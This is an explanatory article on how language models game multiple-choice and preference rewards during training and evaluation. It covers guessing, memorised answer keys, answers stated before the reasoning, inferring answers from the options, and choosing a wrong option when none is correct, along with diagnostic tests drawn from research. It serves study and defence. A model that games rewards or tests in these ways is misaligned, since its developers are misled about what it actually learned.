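# Gaming of fixed-option reward and preference signals in training AI systems

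## How choosing among fixed options becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over the responses it could give.

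Two common sources of reward depend on a choice among options fixed in advance. In the first, the policy answers a multiple-choice question and a program compares its choice with an answer key. In the second, a person or another AI system picks the better of two finished responses. Both signals are inexpensive, but the policy can game them, which is also known as reward hacking, by earning the reward without acquiring the ability or behaviour that the developers wanted to train.

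### A mark against the answer key

The multiple-choice question dates from 1914, when Frederick J. Kelly devised a reading test for schools in Kansas. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes how scoring by hand held the format back until researchers working with IBM built machines to do it. A multiple-choice question has a stem, which is the question itself, and a set of options. The answer key records the one correct option. The others are distractors, wrong answers plausible enough to catch a candidate who has misunderstood something.

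In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 10,178 such questions from medical board examinations. One question describes a 23-year-old pregnant woman with burning on urination and no fever, and asks for the best treatment. The options are five antibiotics and "None of the above", and the answer key gives E, nitrofurantoin. The reward function, a few lines of code, returns 1 if the letter in the response matches the key, 0 if it does not, and −1 if the response ignores the required layout. Apart from the layout penalty, this is the usual multiple-choice reward.

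Training of this kind is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a set of openly documented models. RLVR replaces a learned judge of quality with a program that checks the answer. The Tulu developers applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions where a program can check compliance, and Zhang and colleagues extended it to examination questions. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026), Guo, Ge and colleagues represent a response as a chain of reasoning *c* and a chosen option *a*, and the reward depends only on *a*.

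A single 1 or 0 has to become an instruction to change the policy, and a widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *R*₁ to *R*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

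$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose the policy attempts the question about the pregnant woman eight times and chooses E in three of the attempts. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each correct answer has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The algorithm makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It applies the advantage to every word of a response, so the reasoning that led to a letter also becomes more or less likely.

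The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dividing by a very small standard deviation can also make the updates unstable, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). With or without the division, if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems, given how often a model had solved each one.

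### A preference between two responses

Much of what people want from an AI system, such as tact in a letter of condolence, can't be checked against an answer key, but most people can read two such letters and say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons of this kind. A labeller sees a prompt and two responses and marks one as preferred; some schemes, including the one in *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learned simulations of an environment, also allow a tie. Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of these comparisons. This second model, usually a language model with a small addition, gives any response a score.

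The comparisons contain no scores, only choices, so the fitting needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, after a statistical paper of 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score *r* and that the probability of a labeller preferring response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

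If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is chosen is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

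The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores. InstructGPT, whose recipe was standard around the release of ChatGPT, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to fit its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model learned from responses from an earlier version of the policy and its scores become less trustworthy on text that looks very different.

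Fixed-option rewards and preference signals are closely related, because a preference pair is in effect a question with two options. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses pairs this way. The policy reads two responses and returns A or B, and a program checks whether the letter is correct.

### Guessing, memorising and settling into a habit

Gaming of these signals takes three main forms, and guessing is the easiest to quantify. A model that knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest scores 55% on average, because it also gets a quarter of the remaining 60% right. In general, a model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n* on average. The table applies this formula to the same model with different numbers of options.

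| Options per question | Score from guessing alone | Score if the model knows 40% | Share of its correct answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% | 13% |

A model can guess more accurately by eliminating wrong options. If it can't answer a question but recognises two of the four options as absurd, its guess will be right half the time. A model that knows only 10% of the answers and can rule out two wrong options on each of the remaining questions would therefore score 55% on average. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses among all four options on the rest would get the same score.

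A lucky guess on an exam only inflates the score, but in training it also changes the policy. Guo and colleagues use the term spurious reward for a reward given to a correct choice reached by flawed reasoning. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO cannot solve a question. If the question is open-ended, all eight attempts will probably be wrong, every advantage will be zero, and the policy will learn nothing from it. If the question has four options and the policy guesses, the chance that all eight attempts miss is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%. In the other 90% of cases, at least one attempt is correct by luck, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning preceded it.

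The second form of gaming is memorising the answer key. Exam questions circulate online with their answers, and both can end up in the text a language model learns from, which researchers call contamination. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had seen 45% of the test questions in RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports that ten models scored higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones. Memorisation would explain this, although widely circulated questions may also be easier. Repeating questions during reward training can also lead to memorisation. Zhang and colleagues went through their questions ten times, and with that much repetition a policy can learn the rewarded answers without learning any medicine.

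A policy can also settle into a narrow habit that earns reward on the training questions but is of little use elsewhere. Partway through their training run, Zhang and colleagues saw the policy begin its reasoning by stating the answer ("The correct answer is C") before explaining it. The reasoning section had become much shorter and no longer helped the policy reach an answer. When they penalised this, the policy shifted to other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. They report that nobody had observed this behaviour in training on mathematics or code, and they suspect that the short list of possible answers causes it. Guo and colleagues found that their policies adapted to the number of options, doing best on tests with as many options per question as they had seen in training.

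The three forms do not apply equally to preferences. A model that has to pick the better of two responses can guess and be right half the time. A policy that writes its own responses for a reward model to score has no letter to guess or answer key to recall, so the risk is that it learns a narrow habit. If labellers tended to favour some trait, such as a confident tone, the reward model will have learned to reward it, and the policy can score well by showing that trait everywhere, whether or not it improves the response.

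### When the right answer is not on offer

Often, unlike in the cases so far, none of the options is right. Balepur and colleagues list the usual faults in multiple-choice datasets: the answer key names the wrong option, the question leaves out necessary information, or the wording is ambiguous. In such cases some option still carries the reward of 1, and a policy that picks it gains a positive advantage over one that correctly concludes that no option is right. An option stating that no other option is correct, like the sixth one in the medical example, lets the policy express this conclusion, but it helps only if the key marks it as correct in the cases where it applies.

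The same thing happens with preferences. Two responses may both recommend the wrong drug, one at a dangerous dose and the other at a harmless one. A labeller will sensibly prefer the second. The reward model then learns to score it above the first, and the policy learns to write more like it. The preference pair doesn't record that both responses fail, so training can reward the least bad option as though it were good.

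### Why developers use these signals anyway

Fixed options are used as a training signal mostly because they are convenient. Checking a letter against an answer key takes almost no computation and no human involvement, and the check does not become less accurate as the policy changes, whereas a reward model may. Many multiple-choice questions also already exist. Zhang and colleagues chose them for their "abundant verifiable labels across many domains". This breadth matters because mathematics and programming, where most RLVR began, are unusual in having answers that a machine can check. Preference comparisons can be used where no answer key is possible, and they are easy to collect because the labeller only has to compare two responses, without writing a good one or explaining what makes it good.

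Training on these signals can still improve a model, even when gaming occurs during the same run. The model in *Med-RLVR* matched one trained to imitate correct answers when both were tested on questions of the type used in training, and beat it by about eight percentage points on health questions from a different test. However, this result comes from one small model, and the imitation-trained model had learned to answer without reasoning, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning.

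Researchers have proposed four remedies. The first is to remove the options. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) includes a prompt that has a language model rewrite each multiple-choice question as an open-ended one with a short standard answer. Guo and colleagues propose keeping the options but improving the wrong ones, so that flawed reasoning leads to one of them and earns no reward. A third remedy is to reward declining to choose, as some exams have long done by deducting marks for wrong answers but not for blanks. The fourth is to grade the reasoning as well as the choice, as the DeepSeekMath team did for mathematics by training a model to score each step of a solution.

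## How to tell whether a model is working from the options

A developer choosing among these remedies needs to know how much the options are helping the model, which an ordinary multiple-choice score doesn't measure. To find out, researchers hide the stem, hide the options, or withhold the options until the model has finished reasoning, and then compare the scores.

### Hiding the question

The simplest test is to delete the stem and have the model pick one of the options. If the options contain no clues, a model choosing among *k* of them should score 1/*k* on average. A higher score means that the options contain clues to the right answer. A score clearly below 1/*k* is evidence of clues that draw the model towards wrong answers.

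Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) ran this test and the two others in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 27 language models and 15 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most models beat chance without seeing the questions. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, all beat the strongest ordinary model. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 13 percentage points above chance. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

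A developer can also train a model on the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Where a benchmark had no separate training questions, they split it at random, trained on one half and tested on the other. On MMLU-Pro, an exam collection with ten options per question, the trained model scored 41%, compared with 23% for the same model without this training and 10% for chance. After correcting for lucky guesses with the formula for knowledge plus guessing, the trained model could identify the answer on about 34% of the questions. Another classifier might find patterns that this one missed, so this result is a lower bound on how often the answer can be identified from the options alone.

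The trained version of the test is more relevant to reinforcement learning because a policy, like the classifier, receives feedback on thousands of questions from the same source and can learn clues it would not have used at the start.

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, provides a dated but clear example of such clues. One question asks about the real meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon". Two of the four options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. The third is secret drug use, and the fourth, the loss of innocence in children, is the odd one out and the correct answer. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis in which a decision tree built on such rules could in theory reach almost 80% without the question. A language model applying the rules scored about two-thirds, against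 22% for random guessing. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that has only two options per question, and Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 83% on it, where chance is 50%.

*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses two simple controls that help to interpret such results. One is a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data. It scored about 28% on 3,842 medical questions, so a model must score higher than that before its accuracy counts as evidence that it uses the question. The other control pairs each stem with the options of a different question. A model that relies on the stem should then fall to chance, while one that relies on the options may still find the keyed answer.

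If a model succeeds without the stem, some answers can be found from the options alone, but the model may not find them that way when the stem is present. TruthfulQA's developers, for instance, found that models probably don't use the shortcuts in its options when they see the questions and have no worked examples to learn from.

### The same question with and without options

The second test keeps the stem and removes the options, so that the model has to answer in its own words. The score almost always falls, but part of the fall is only the loss of lucky guesses. Raman and colleagues therefore use an exploitation score. If *A*_MC is the accuracy with *k* options and *A*_FT the accuracy in free text, the score is

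$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, and 60% of the same questions in free text. Then *E* is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.20. Equivalently, knowledge plus blind guessing would give a score of 0.60 + 0.40/4, or 70%, and the model scores 20 points higher. An *E* of zero means that knowledge and blind guessing explain the whole gap between the two formats. *E* can be negative if the distractors lead the model away from answers it would have given without the options.

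The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random, which is crude but sometimes accurate. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about how neural networks train, varied the number of options from one to ten and found that the formula fitted four models' accuracy well. The fit looks slightly better than it is because, with only one option, predicted and actual accuracy are both automatically 100%.

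In the comparison by Raman and colleagues, models above roughly 50 billion parameters did far better with options than without. The first version of the paper put the difference at 20 to 30 points and a revised version at 30 to 40, with larger differences for reasoning models. Nearly every model still did better with options after the correction for guessing. Among reasoning models, size did not predict exploitation, and the three highest exploitation scores came from models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly a ceiling effect. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the questions correctly in free text, so even a perfect score with four options would give it an *E* of only 17 points.

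A cleaner demonstration starts with questions that never had options. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, took SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and added five plausible wrong answers to each correct one. GPT-4.1 drafted the wrong answers with human involvement. Qwen3-4B had answered 3% of the original questions correctly. With six options, its expected score from knowledge plus guessing was

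$$0.03 + 0.97 \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.19$$

It scored 34%. The three larger models in the experiment also beat the same prediction.

| Model | Without options | Knowledge plus guessing | With six options | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 19.2% | 34% | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14% | 28.3% | 39% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 53.3% | 68% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 57.5% | 77% | 19.5 |

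The experiment doesn't show how the models used the options. They may have recognised answers they couldn't recall, as a person might recognise a minor politician's name in a list, and that is a kind of knowledge. Elimination would also be enough to explain the results. If Qwen3-4B could rule out three of the six options on every question it couldn't answer, it would score about 35%. Clues in the way GPT-4.1 writes wrong answers could have the same effect. A test with the stem hidden would help to tell these explanations apart.

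A model may get a question right with options and wrong without them because it works out a slightly wrong answer and picks the nearest option. It gets credit it doesn't deserve, but it has at least attempted the problem. Raman and colleagues found that this accounted for about 23% of such cases when the model was a reasoning model. The share was much higher for some ordinary models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

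The size of the gap also depends heavily on which questions are compared. A question such as "Which of the following statements are true?" can't be answered without its options, so failing it isn't evidence that a model was working from them. Raman and colleagues removed questions whose stems contained such phrases or did not end in a full stop or question mark, which left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, or 59%. Liu, Li and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of 1,000 questions from the same benchmark and found only 49% suitable for use without options. A filter that looks for phrases probably misses some questions that need their options.

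On the questions that passed their stricter filter, Liu, Li and colleagues found small gaps for the strongest models. GPT-5-mini scored 87.3% with options and 85.9% without. With ten options, knowledge plus blind guessing would give 87.3%, so *E* is zero. For Llama-3.3-70B, which fell from 71.0% to 61.4% without options, *E* is about 6 points. So on some sets of questions, a strong model can gain nothing from the options beyond blind guessing, even when its raw score drops without them.

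The drops are much larger in medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen current models and saw mean accuracy fall from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the options. They withheld options from every question in three exam collections, including questions that depend on them. Another language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the key, so a defensible treatment that differed from the keyed one would count as an error. The true effect of the options is therefore probably smaller than 31 points, though unlikely to be zero.

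The strongest models do not always lose the most accuracy when the options are removed. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), removing the options lowered accuracy by 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 21.3 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. A weaker model has more questions to guess on, so the raw drop in accuracy is a poor way to compare models of different ability.

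### Letting the model reason first

The third test has two stages. First, the model sees only the stem, reasons and gives a provisional answer. The researcher then shows it the options and has it choose the one that matches its answer. The model cannot eliminate options or work backwards from them during the first stage, and a program can still mark the final letter. Raman and colleagues concluded that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text ability when models could reason only before they saw the options.

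They also combined this test with the first one to measure the extra benefit of having the question and options together from the start. They subtracted the options-only score from the ordinary multiple-choice score to remove what the model could get without the question, and subtracted chance from the reason-first score to make the two comparable. The extra benefit is the first result minus the second. If a model scores 85% with four options in the usual format, 35% from the options alone and 65% when it reasons first, the extra benefit is (85 − 35) − (65 − 25), or 10 points. A model could gain this benefit by substituting each option into an equation instead of solving it, which is impossible without the question. All but one of the models in this comparison showed a positive benefit, and the Qwen3 models showed a larger one than any ordinary model.

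This works only if the model does not reason again in the second stage. An ordinary model can return a single letter, but most reasoning models reason before every answer and can start eliminating options as soon as they see them. Qwen3 models were usable because their reasoning can be switched off. For other reasoning models, Raman and colleagues suggest sometimes replacing the right answer with "none of the above" in the second stage, which makes elimination less reliable.

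A model can also make mistakes when matching its provisional answer to an option. In one evaluation, Qwen2.5-32B chose the wrong option 67.5% of the time after giving the right answer in free text, while Llama-3-8B did so less than 1% of the time. The evaluation corrected for this by counting a question as solved if the model got it right either in free text or when choosing an option. A developer who skips this correction could mistake matching errors for poor reasoning, and would then overstate how much the model depends on the options.

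Keeping the provisional answer also helps to diagnose the model's mistakes. Test writers often design each distractor to catch a particular mistake, so that the wrong choice shows what went wrong. But *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that a model's wrong choice is often misleading about the mistake it actually made.

### Shallow tricks and reasonable inference

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that success without the question is not always cheating. They tested twelve models on three benchmarks, with and without the question, and compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. But reasoning improved accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and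 letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised its options-only accuracy only slightly.

This is in some tension with the large lead Raman and colleagues found for reasoning models. But they mostly compared different models, which vary in much besides reasoning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compared each model with itself, which is better evidence of what reasoning adds at the moment of answering, though it reveals less about what reasoning training may already have taught the model.

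They then read 180 of the written reasoning traces from ARC. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts about the options, discarded false statements, identified what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. When a model guessed the question and chose correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Inferring a question from its possible answers takes knowledge of the subject, and students with partial knowledge do something similar.

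A written trace need not reflect how a model reached its choice, although these traces passed three standard checks. Memorisation is harder to rule out. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct hidden medical questions from their options, and treated success as a sign that the model had seen the question before. The strongest models reconstructed one in four. Skilled inference could also explain this, and neither team could inspect the training data to find out. However, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that accuracy held up on the questions the models could not reconstruct, which suggests that the scores did not come mainly from memorisation.

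Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that a model that infers the missing question from the options has shown real knowledge. This argument is persuasive for a test of ability but weaker for a training signal, because the reward is meant to teach the policy to answer the stem. A user who asks about a rash will not supply four diagnoses to reason back from. A policy that infers the answer from the options, however cleverly, gets the reward without practising the skill the developer wanted.

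### Checking a training set before using it

A developer would start by setting aside the questions that can't be answered without their options, because they can't be used in a comparison with free-text answers. Searching for phrases such as "which of the following" is a quick first step, and a language model can check the remaining questions. The excluded questions can still be used in the options-only test.

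That test is best run in both forms. The developer trains a small model on the options from half the questions and tests it on the other half, keeping near-duplicates on the same side of the split so that the model can't succeed by memorizing answers. The developer also prompts the policy with only the options, before any reward training. With 1,000 four-option questions, chance will usually produce a score within about 2.7 percentage points of 25%, so a score of 27% means little, while 35% is a clear warning.

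Results on single questions need more care because a model with a fixed but irrelevant preference, such as for the longest option, will choose the correct answer to some questions every time. Repeating the attempt or reordering the options won't show that this is a coincidence. Agreement between several unrelated models is better evidence that the options contain a real clue, and so is a reasoning trace in which the model identifies the clue. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger give an example in which the question is which item best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question by picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. It could no longer find the answer when they replaced the car engine with a gas stove.

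Next, the developer runs the policy on the suitable questions with and without options and calculates *E*, marking the free-text answers by a method that accepts paraphrases. The developer then gets a third score by having the policy reason first and choose afterwards on the same questions. The most important questions to examine are those the policy often gets right with options but never without them, because on these a multiple-choice reward is most likely to reinforce an answer the policy could not have produced itself. By keeping a few hundred questions out of training, the developer can repeat all three tests as training proceeds and see whether *E* is rising.

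## What models do when the right answer is not offered

Almost all the tests described so far that show options include the right answer among them, and reward training usually does too. To find out whether models can reject every option, researchers remove the right answer from ordinary multiple-choice questions.

### Two kinds of error

Researchers use three designs, which are easy to confuse because each involves some form of "none of the above". In a replacement test, "none of the above" replaces the right answer and becomes the correct choice. In a deletion test, researchers remove the right answer and list no "none" option, but tell the model that it may say no option is correct. In an addition test, researchers add "none" and keep the right answer, so choosing "none" is a mistake.

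Replacement and deletion tests detect forced guessing, in which a model picks a wrong option when it should reject the whole list. They can't detect needless refusal, because refusing is always correct in them, so a model that answered "none" to everything would score 100%. An addition test detects needless refusal but not forced guessing. A model that always answered "none" would score zero, but one that never did would keep its ordinary score, even though it can't reject a bad list.

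Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models that accept images to match a photograph of a bird with one of four descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 64.9% of the questions correctly, and 64.1% when "none" was added as a fifth option. When "none" replaced the right description in the same questions, the model chose it only 3.2% of the time. Picking at random would have given 25%, so the model was avoiding "none".

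InternVL2.5-8B, a model of similar size, fell from 62.5% to 59.3% in the addition test and chose "none" 17.7% of the time in the replacement test. It refused more often on photographs of dogs, losing almost nine points when "none" was added and choosing "none" 33.5% of the time when that was correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never refused, yet the addition test alone would have made it look more reliable.

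### How often models guess

Researchers first documented forced guessing in older models. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then replaced the right answer with "none". GPT-4o chose "none" on about 60% of these questions, and Llama 3 70B did so on less than 25%.

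More recent models still tend to pick a wrong option when the right one is missing. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on questions about videos. In one question, the correct option is a news report about the history of Christmas decorations, and the wrong options are a documentary on holiday recipes, a travel vlog about Christmas markets and a craft tutorial. The models answered between 52% and 69% of the original questions correctly, but when "none" replaced the correct option, they chose it only 8% to 41% of the time. When the correct option was simply deleted, nine of the eleven declined to answer less than 17% of the time. The highest rate, 62%, came from a model that mostly produced garbled, invented dialogue, so it probably doesn't reflect a real ability to decline.

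In another version of the test, the right answer was missing and the models were not told that they could decline. No model objected more than 2.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of what models can notice, because the prompt told them to reply with a letter from the given choices. But this version is the closest to reward training, where faulty questions come without a warning.

Telling a model to reason through each option in turn helped. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none" 48% of the time in the replacement test, up from 17%, and 50% of the time in the deletion test, up from 16%, while its accuracy on the original questions fell by three points. The new prompt also reminded the model to choose "none" if nothing else fitted, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. Without an addition test, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from a greater general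 tendency to reject the options.

### Answer pooling

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, describe a method they call answer pooling, which makes elimination harder and can also test for forced guessing. They take several questions about the same passage and merge all the options into one list. The model then matches each question to an answer, using each option at most once. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. In the ordinary format, random guessing gets all five right about once in 1,000 attempts. With the pooled list the probability is

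$$\frac{(20-5)!}{20!} = \frac{1}{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about once in 1.9 million.

A model that recognises the right answer should find it in either the ordinary or the pooled list, provided no other option also answers the question. Eltahir and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy that models lose with the pooled list as credit they had earned in the ordinary format by eliminating wrong options. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. When the researchers filled the longer list with answers to questions about other passages, every model did at least as well as in the ordinary format, so the length of the list did not cause the losses.

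Calling the loss "elimination credit" still overstates the role of elimination, because pooling adds tempting new wrong answers as well as removing the short list. Eltahir and colleagues traced the drop for Gemini 3.6 Flash to the options of neighbouring questions. A model with real but imprecise knowledge of the passage would lose accuracy in the same way.

To test for forced guessing, they deleted two of the five right answers from each list and told the model that it could answer "none". They then asked the same questions one at a time, once as a deletion test and once with "none" printed among the options. In the second version, "none" appeared in every question and replaced a wrong option where the right answer remained, so this version also measures how often a model chooses "none" when the right answer is available. The table shows results for five of the eleven models.

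| Model | Guessed, pooled list | Guessed, deletion test | Guessed, "none" printed | Refused needlessly, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 18.9% |

In the deletion test, the rate of forced guessing ranged from 12.0% to 97.5% across the eleven models. The models had reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so some would probably do better in normal use. The best of them also did worse on harder material. With pooled lists, Gemini 3.8 Flash guessed on 17% of the unanswerable questions about passages and 54% of those about medical images.

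### Knowing the answer is not enough

Some forced guesses happen because a model that doesn't know the right answer can hardly notice that it is missing, but ignorance doesn't explain all of them. In the experiments by Liu, Li and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 61.4% of the suitable MMLU-Pro questions without options. When "none" replaced the right answer among the options for the same questions, the model chose it only 22.9% of the time. So on at least 38% of the questions, it picked a wrong option even though it could produce the right answer unaided. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives at least 16%.

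The calculation doesn't work on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. All four models tested chose "none" more often than they answered correctly without options, so ignorance could explain many more of the failures there.

The video study by Wang, Lin and colleagues agrees with the MMLU-Pro result. All nine models it analysed were more likely to choose "none" on questions they had originally answered correctly. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the published figures imply that it did so on about 23% of those questions and about 5% of the others. Knowledge clearly helps, but on more than three quarters of the questions it had originally answered correctly, the model still failed to notice that the answer was missing. Some of those original answers will have been lucky guesses, but too few to explain all the misses.

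Liu, Li and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before choosing an answer. They took questions that a model answered correctly at first but got wrong once "none" replaced the right answer, and had a language model judge whether the reasoning supported the final choice. The judge found a mismatch on 18% of these questions before the replacement and 50% after it. The rate over all questions would be lower, because this sample includes only those where the replacement caused a failure.

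In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B sees a picture of dense trees and has to name the type of environment. The original options are shopping mall, street, forest and home. After the replacement they are shopping mall, street, home and "none of the above". The model rejects the mall and the street, and rejects home because the scene is too large and natural. It then rejects "none" on the grounds that the environment can be identified as a forest, and answers C, home. (C had been the letter for forest, so a remembered letter may have played a part.)

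In other cases, the model's reasoning changes to fit the options offered. GPT-4.1 had to name the medium of a painting by Margaret Gere. When egg tempera was an option, it described a matte, chalky surface typical of egg tempera. After that option was removed, it described the same painting as rich and layered, called this characteristic of oil paint, and chose oil. Because the reasoning and the choice agree, a check for mismatches between them would miss this failure.

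### Why models pick a wrong option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed that models select the least wrong option by comparing the options with one another, without checking whether the best one is good enough. The option "None" describes nothing in the passage or picture, so it would compare badly with any plausible description.

If this is right, models should find it easier to choose "none" when the other options are absurd, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that they do. When the wrong options for a photograph of a dog came from unrelated subjects, both models chose "none" every time it was correct. In the video study, most of the open models chose "none" less often on questions about the order of events, where the wrong options resembled the missing answer more closely than on other questions. Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none" on only 2.3% of questions that required reasoning about time.

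Showing more of the video also made the problem worse. Giving Gemma 3 12B sixteen different frames instead of eight cut its refusal rate in the deletion test from 24.5% to 18.4%. Padding the eight frames to sixteen by repeating the last one left the rate almost unchanged, at 23.3%, so the new images mattered more than the longer input. This is probably because more footage contains more details that a wrong option can match.

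Two other findings seem to show models choosing the least wrong option but are harder to interpret. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that a model's confidence in its choice barely fell when the right answer was removed. They measured confidence as a share of the probability divided among the possible replies, so a high value may mean only that the model rated one wrong option more probable than the others. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o judged each option separately and accepted 27% of the wrong options from one exam collection as correct. A general tendency to say yes would produce the same result, and Liu, Li and colleagues observed such a tendency when they turned options into true-or-false statements.

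Least-wrong selection also doesn't explain the forest example well, because the model had rejected "home" in writing before choosing it. Obedience to the format explains this better. Models have seen many questions where one listed option is correct and the reply must be its letter, and they may follow that pattern even when it contradicts their own reasoning. Wang, Lin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Góral and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions made them worse at detecting when a list has no valid option.

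The clearest evidence for obedience comes from the answer-pooling experiments, because the questions stay the same and only the way of declining changes. Qwen3-8B guessed on 97.5% of the unanswerable questions when it only had permission to decline, and on 45.7% when "none" was a printed option. Its knowledge of the passages can't explain the difference, since that was the same in both cases. Part of the improvement came from choosing "none" more freely overall, as the model also refused 18.9% of the answerable questions, but it still chose "none" far more often when that was correct.

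MiMo-VL, a model trained with RLVR, shows a similar split in the video study. It chose "none" 40.9% of the time in the replacement test, the highest rate of the eleven models, but declined only 8.8% of the time in the deletion test. Reward training may have made it better at choosing among listed options without making it more willing to reject them all, but this can't be determined without a version of the model from before that training.

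Obedience can't be the whole explanation either, because the dog questions had the same format whether the wrong options were absurd or plausible. Both mechanisms seem to contribute, but their relative importance is unknown because none of these studies varied both the plausibility of the options and how models could decline.

### When models choose "none" too often

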